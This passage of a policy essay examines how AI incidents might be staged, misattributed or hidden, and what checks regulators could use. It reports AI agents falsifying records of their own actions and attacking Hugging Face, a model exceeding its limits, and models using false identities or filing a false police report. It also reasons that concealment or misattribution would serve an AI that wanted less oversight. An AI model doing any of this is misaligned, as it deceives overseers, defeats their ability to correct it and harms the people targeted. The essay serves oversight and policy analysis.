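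| Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers, 2025 | Anthropic, perhaps also the hackers | Mostly evidence that Anthropic has not published | No independent confirmation yet | A hearing in Congress |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Promoters and cryptocurrency holders | Nothing conclusive | Unsettled | No rule |
| Matplotlib dispute, 2026 | The agent's operator | Nothing conclusive | Unsettled | No rule |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | OpenAI, if the publicity impressed customers | Matching records at two companies, then transcripts | 5 days for the culprit, 41 for the motive | A bill that has not passed |
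| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Anthropic | Restarting the models with altered evidence | 41 days to revise the first account | No rule |
| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | Nobody | Anthropic's transcript | 72 days before Anthropic noticed | No rule |

### Who deceived, and whether they wanted to change policy

People set out to deceive at Mukden, at the Winter Olympics and in New Hampshire, and Cruise admitted filing a false report. Several other false accounts began as mistakes. The Texas constable inferred too much from where a body lay, and Anthropic seems to have believed its July explanation. AI systems also produced falsehoods, including the Philadelphia witness statement and the doctored transcripts at OpenAI, but only while carrying out tasks people had set.

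Few of the deceivers wanted to change policy. The Mukden plotters did, and Cruise wanted to influence a federal investigation into the company. Kramer is the only person in the table who says he staged an incident to get AI regulated.

Knowing who gained from an incident does little to show who deceived. After the Hugging Face attack, a senior OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to require AI companies to submit their technology to outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that had learned from the attack might do this, but so might one trying to profit from its own failure, because a large company can afford audits more easily than a small competitor.

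### When officials acted before anyone knew the cause

Officials often acted before the facts were known. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. That day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still trying to understand what had happened (Fortune, 2026). People then thought that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. A month later, outside investigators put the number at about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

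Acting early did not usually lead to capture. Flight 800 is the clearest case of capture, Cruise is probably a brief one, and Mukden is uncertain. The FCC's robocall ruling and the federal crash-reporting order would have been the same even if officials had known all the facts, because neither depended on what had caused the incident. The risk of capture therefore depends less on how fast a government acts than on how much its rule relies on a claim about the cause.

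According to a news report that Representative Lieu's office republished, the Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Investigators usually establish intent last. Someone who secretly ordered an attack through a competitor's model could make it look like a loss of control, and the competitor would then receive the shutdown order. Waiting for certainty in an emergency would be worse than risking this mistake, so the sensible precaution is to make shutdown orders easy to reverse.

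### Kinds of staging with no documented example

The table contains no case of an AI company staging an incident to obtain rules, a campaigner staging one to win a pause in AI development, a foreign state staging one to get another country's models restricted, or an AI system staging one to shape its own regulation. This is only weak evidence that such things have not happened, because a deception can appear in the table only after someone exposes it. The Mukden deception took seventeen years to expose, and AI agents capable of this sort of deception are very new.

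People speculate most about an AI system staging an incident, and the events of 2026 provide an argument that this is feasible. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used false identities to win strangers' trust. OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false report to the police. A staged incident would need little more than a false identity, false records and a false report, which an AI system could in principle combine.

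Agents that each run for only a few days might still carry out a longer plot by sharing the work. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents could divide up a large project. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so that the group could learn from the results. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single organiser.

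The argument is convincing about ability, but it leaves out motive. Every falsehood in these examples served a task that people had set, or a shortcut to completing one, and nothing published suggests that the models' reasoning involved regulators. The examples also come from different models, and in some of them the testers had switched off safeguards, so together they don't show that any one of these models would stage an incident.

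Secrecy would also be harder than it was in these examples. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their forgeries in their reasoning, which the company's staff could read. An AI system trying to deceive a government would have to hide its purpose from its developer for weeks while investigators searched for an explanation.

An AI system would also have no clear reason to stage an alarming incident, since the likely result would be tighter control. It might gain if the blame fell on a rival model, but that assumes it cares about competition between companies. A system that wanted less oversight would do better to conceal a real incident or blame it on a careless user or a faulty test, so concealment and misattribution are more plausible dangers than staging.

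Mythos 5's written reasoning has already misled Anthropic about why the model attacked real systems, even though the model wasn't trying to influence policy. Regulators can be misled in the same way, so they should prepare for this kind of case first.

Researchers could test for the missing motive directly by asking many copies of a model to write an incident report, telling half that the report will decide how strictly the government regulates the model and the other half that it will decide something unrelated. If the first half falsified more, that would be evidence of a motive. The result would be less reliable if the model detected that it was being tested.

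### How much a check on reports achieves

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a check can do. Suppose a regulator receives 100 incident reports, 80 true and 20 false. Its check accepts 95% of the true reports and 30% of the false ones. Later, forgers learn the check's criteria, and 90% of their reports pass.

| | Received | Accepted at first | Accepted after forgers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
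| True reports | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| False reports | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| False share | 20% | 7% | 19% |

At first the check cuts the share of accepted reports that are false from 20% to 7%. After the forgers adapt, 18 of the 94 accepted reports are false, or 19%, which is barely better than with no check. The regulator still rejects four true reports, and it may now trust the reports it accepts more than it should.

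By Bayes' rule, a check on incident reports is useful only while true and false reports pass it at different rates. Checking whether a screenshot looks right will probably stop being useful quickly, because a forger can keep editing the image until it does. Requesting the developer's stored copy of the conversation should stay useful for longer, because the forger would have to alter a record that someone else holds.

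A second check of that kind, if it also accepted 95% of true reports and 30% of false ones, would leave about 72 true reports and five false ones, returning the false share to 7%. But the regulator would reject nearly eight true reports instead of four. If one forged file could satisfy both checks, the second would add almost no protection.

Forgers may also respond by sending more false reports. If they doubled their output to 40 and 90% still passed, about a third of the accepted reports would be false. A good check can instead deter forgers, and game theory can help predict when it will.

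### When better attribution deters attackers

In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered that someone was breaking into military computer networks. It initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case and others to introduce a model of how uncertainty about the culprit affects the number of attacks.

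The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some code, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal can suggest an attack when there was none (a false alarm), fail to reveal a real attack (a detection failure), or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification).

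An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y by punishing a guilty attacker, but punishing an innocent one costs her 1 − y. The best strategies are then:

attack if x > chance of retaliation after attacking − chance of retaliation after not attacking

retaliate if the probability that the suspect is guilty > 1 − y

When one attacker becomes more aggressive, a defender suspects the others less. If North Korea starts attacking more often, the defender becomes more likely to blame it for any given attack and less likely to blame Russia, so Russia faces less risk and attacks more. Baliga and his co-authors cite the Winter Olympics attack as an example. According to American officials, Russian hackers routed that attack through North Korean internet addresses.

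Some improvements in attribution always deter attacks in the model:

- reducing false alarms
- detecting more attacks when the defender can correctly identify who carried out the additional ones
- detecting more attacks without changing how well the defender can tell attackers apart
- missing an attack altogether instead of receiving a signal too weak to justify retaliating against the real attacker

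The reason for the last of these is that a vague signal from one attacker makes the same signal weaker evidence against another attacker, so the defender becomes reluctant to punish anyone.

That is also why better detection can backfire. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first Israel attacks at four-fifths of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran then learns to detect Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these look like Saudi attacks. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran is no longer sure enough of its source to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

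Looking for too much certainty can also backfire. Suppose there is one possible attacker, with x = 1/3 and y = 1/2. An attack sets off an alarm three-quarters of the time, but the alarm also sounds in a quarter of the cases with no attack. If the defender always retaliated after an alarm, the attacker would never attack, every alarm would be false, and retaliating would make no sense. If she never retaliated, the attacker would always attack. The two sides settle where an alarm leaves the defender exactly undecided, with a guilt probability of one-half. If p is the chance of an attack, this means:

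¾p ÷ [¾p + ¼(1 − p)] = ½, so p = ¼

Now suppose the defender discovers a piece of code that proves guilt, but can find it in only a quarter of attacks. Another half of attacks set off the ordinary alarm without the code. An alarm without the code has become less convincing, because the code might have been there if the attack were real. The calculation becomes:

½p ÷ [½p + ¼(1 − p)] = ½, so p = ⅓

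Better evidence has raised the chance of an attack from a quarter to a third. Baliga and colleagues conclude that seeking near-certainty is usually a mistake if the aim is deterrence.

In the model, a hacker who wants to frame someone prefers a target that is already aggressive and easy to detect, identify or imitate. For AI, that would be a company whose models have recently misbehaved in a well-publicised, recognisable way. An incident that fits an AI model's reputation perfectly therefore deserves a little extra suspicion, as did Kaspersky's match that seemed "too good to be true".

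The model fits staged AI incidents imperfectly. Its attackers want to avoid a response, whereas someone who stages an incident to influence policy wants one, provided it falls on somebody else. Misidentification then does even more damage, because it produces the response that person wanted. The defender in the model also suffers for punishing the innocent, while a legislator who regulates the wrong danger may face no consequences. And nobody knows whether the threat of punishment would deter an AI system.

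Even so, the point about false alarms applies well to AI. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, which turned out to be a simulation by hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party. AI companies regularly run similar exercises. If they privately registered large ones with a regulator beforehand, officials could quickly tell an exercise from an attack.

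### Records that are hard to change afterwards

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. One common design uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes at all. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If an outside body holds a copy of a recent fingerprint, the developer can't rewrite earlier entries without creating a mismatch with that copy. The outside body doesn't need to see the log's contents.

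Such a log would have helped most in the Hugging Face case, where investigators could not rule out that agents had edited their message board. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover them all in the time available, so the investigators estimated them and checked the estimates against 20 exact timestamps OpenAI had retrieved. In the matplotlib dispute, a dated fingerprint of each version of the agent's instruction file would have shown whether the history the operator released was genuine.

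But a log of this kind also preserves false entries. OpenAI's agents made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another, so the entry was false from the start. To prevent this, the recorder would have to be outside the agent's reach and log what the computer executed. Such a recorder would not have corrected Anthropic's July account, which misinterpreted genuine records.

The main drawback is the risk to privacy. Sidhu and colleagues warn that incident logs may contain users' data and that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed their names. Keeping only fingerprints of the logs outside the company reduces this risk, but the company could still delete the logs themselves, and investigators could then prove only that records were missing.

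Certified logs could also backfire in the way Baliga and colleagues describe. Once some reports come with a certified log, officials may doubt a genuine report from a victim who has none. Logging therefore has to be compulsory for developers, and officials should not expect the same proof from the public.

### Preserving the evidence before fixing the problem

AI evidence disappears at different speeds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. The text a model is processing and the contents of its working memory may vanish almost immediately, while the trained model can last for years. A company may also update a model without telling anyone, so an outsider who later repeats the same request may be testing a different version.

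Anthropic could restart its models from the middle of an incident because it still had the models and the transcripts. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't do this with the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. The shutdown was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but a preserved model is of little use as evidence unless investigators can run it.

Preserving evidence can conflict with safety. Copying a compromised system before repairing it takes time, during which the attack may continue, and the copy may contain stolen passwords or a model that others would like to steal. Requiring a copy first would still be worthwhile when copying takes minutes, with an exception for immediate danger. This requirement would not have exposed the robocall or the Texas error any sooner, because the important evidence survived in both cases.

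### An investigator with a right to look

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show why access matters. An AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised payment. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, hidden instructions from an outsider, a model update or weak permissions. The firm has the logs, and the developer has the model and its training data, but an outside regulator may see only what the assistant said and did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect the regulator to reach the least certain conclusion, although it is the one that has to make policy.

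A legal right of access would change that. With it, investigators might have obtained the Japanese consul's cable in 1932, the full Cruise video on the first day and the matplotlib operator's messages. At OpenAI, they could have chosen their own dates. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) said that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts suggesting a broader operation than OpenAI had acknowledged.

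No current law provides quite this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation, and that California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. The EU has a scientific panel that can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the panel cannot compel access on its own. In November the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed model access and independent verification among the gaps in UK law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Experts in the United States have called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).

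Legal powers do not guarantee cooperation. In March 2024, while the NTSB was investigating a blowout on an Alaska Airlines jet, its chair told the Senate that Boeing had not named 25 workers whom investigators wanted to interview. Boeing replied that the request was recent and that it had now supplied the names (Fortune, 2024). An AI board would also be expensive, hold valuable secrets and have to recruit from the companies it investigates. It could be slow, as the NTSB was in Texas. Still, it is hard to find another safeguard that would have helped in more of these cases.

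### Asking the victim

Corroboration from a victim is much easier to get. Hugging Face's own records made it very unlikely that OpenAI had invented the July attack, and the White House could say within a day that Biden had not recorded the robocall. A regulator could privately contact a few of the roughly 30 organisations that Anthropic said Chinese hackers had targeted. That would test Anthropic's account without publishing the victims' names.

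Victims can seldom say why an incident happened, and some never notice it. Some may lie, and others may have little influence, as China found when it contested Japan's account of the Mukden incident. Asking victims publicly may also deter organisations that expect embarrassment from reporting incidents at all.

### Provisional findings and rules that expire

Publishing findings as provisional, as the NTSB did in Texas, lets officials act on what investigators know so far. But readers tend to remember the first version, and a company can use the label "provisional" to excuse vagueness.

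Review clauses apply the same idea to rules. An emergency measure could expire after a year unless the government renewed it, and an official finding about the cause could trigger an earlier review. The trigger matters because a fixed date alone would have worked poorly after Flight 800, when investigators needed years to determine the cause. With such a clause, Congress would have had to reconsider its anti-terrorism measures once it learned about the fuel tank, though it might have kept some for other reasons.

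Temporary rules make planning harder for companies and give lobbyists a second chance to weaken a good law. Governments may also renew them out of habit. Review clauses are therefore best kept for costly measures that depend on a disputed account of what caused the incident. A simple duty to report incidents doesn't need one. Review clauses would not have helped at Mukden, because no review could have made the army leave.

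### Does demanding proof help people who hide incidents?

The main objection to requiring proof is that the people who hold it often have something to hide. If a government refuses to act without proof, a company can keep its records private and then describe every allegation as unproven. Such a requirement would have helped Cruise. False alarms may also be a smaller problem than unreported incidents. KQED points out that nobody in state or federal government can say how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

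Good evidence supports this worry. Nguyen and colleagues note that nearly everything the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from one conference talk and documents from three companies or investigators, and that at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI have since become known. OpenAI did not tell Representative Greg Casar how many times an internal model had exceeded its authorised limits in the past year, according to a follow-up letter from his office. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when it received the report (Fortune, 2026).

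The best reply is to require more proof for stronger actions. A credible but unproven report should be enough for a regulator to order a company to preserve its records and answer questions. Stronger evidence could justify a temporary restriction. A permanent and costly rule that depends on a particular cause should wait until someone independent has established that cause. If a company cannot produce records that the law required it to keep, the regulator should be free to assume that they would have counted against it, so that secrecy is no longer an advantage.

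Legislators can also ask whether they would still want a rule if the incident turned out to be false. In September, campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to adopt binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits, citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers. Their case does not depend on any one account, so a single correction would not undo it. But several incidents count as separate evidence only if they don't all rely on the same company's claims.

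This reply does not help if nobody outside a company has heard of the incident, because a regulator can't demand records of something it doesn't know about. The public then depends on victims who notice and employees who speak up. Nguyen and colleagues say OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, and the British committee lists weak whistleblower protection among the gaps it wants the government to close.
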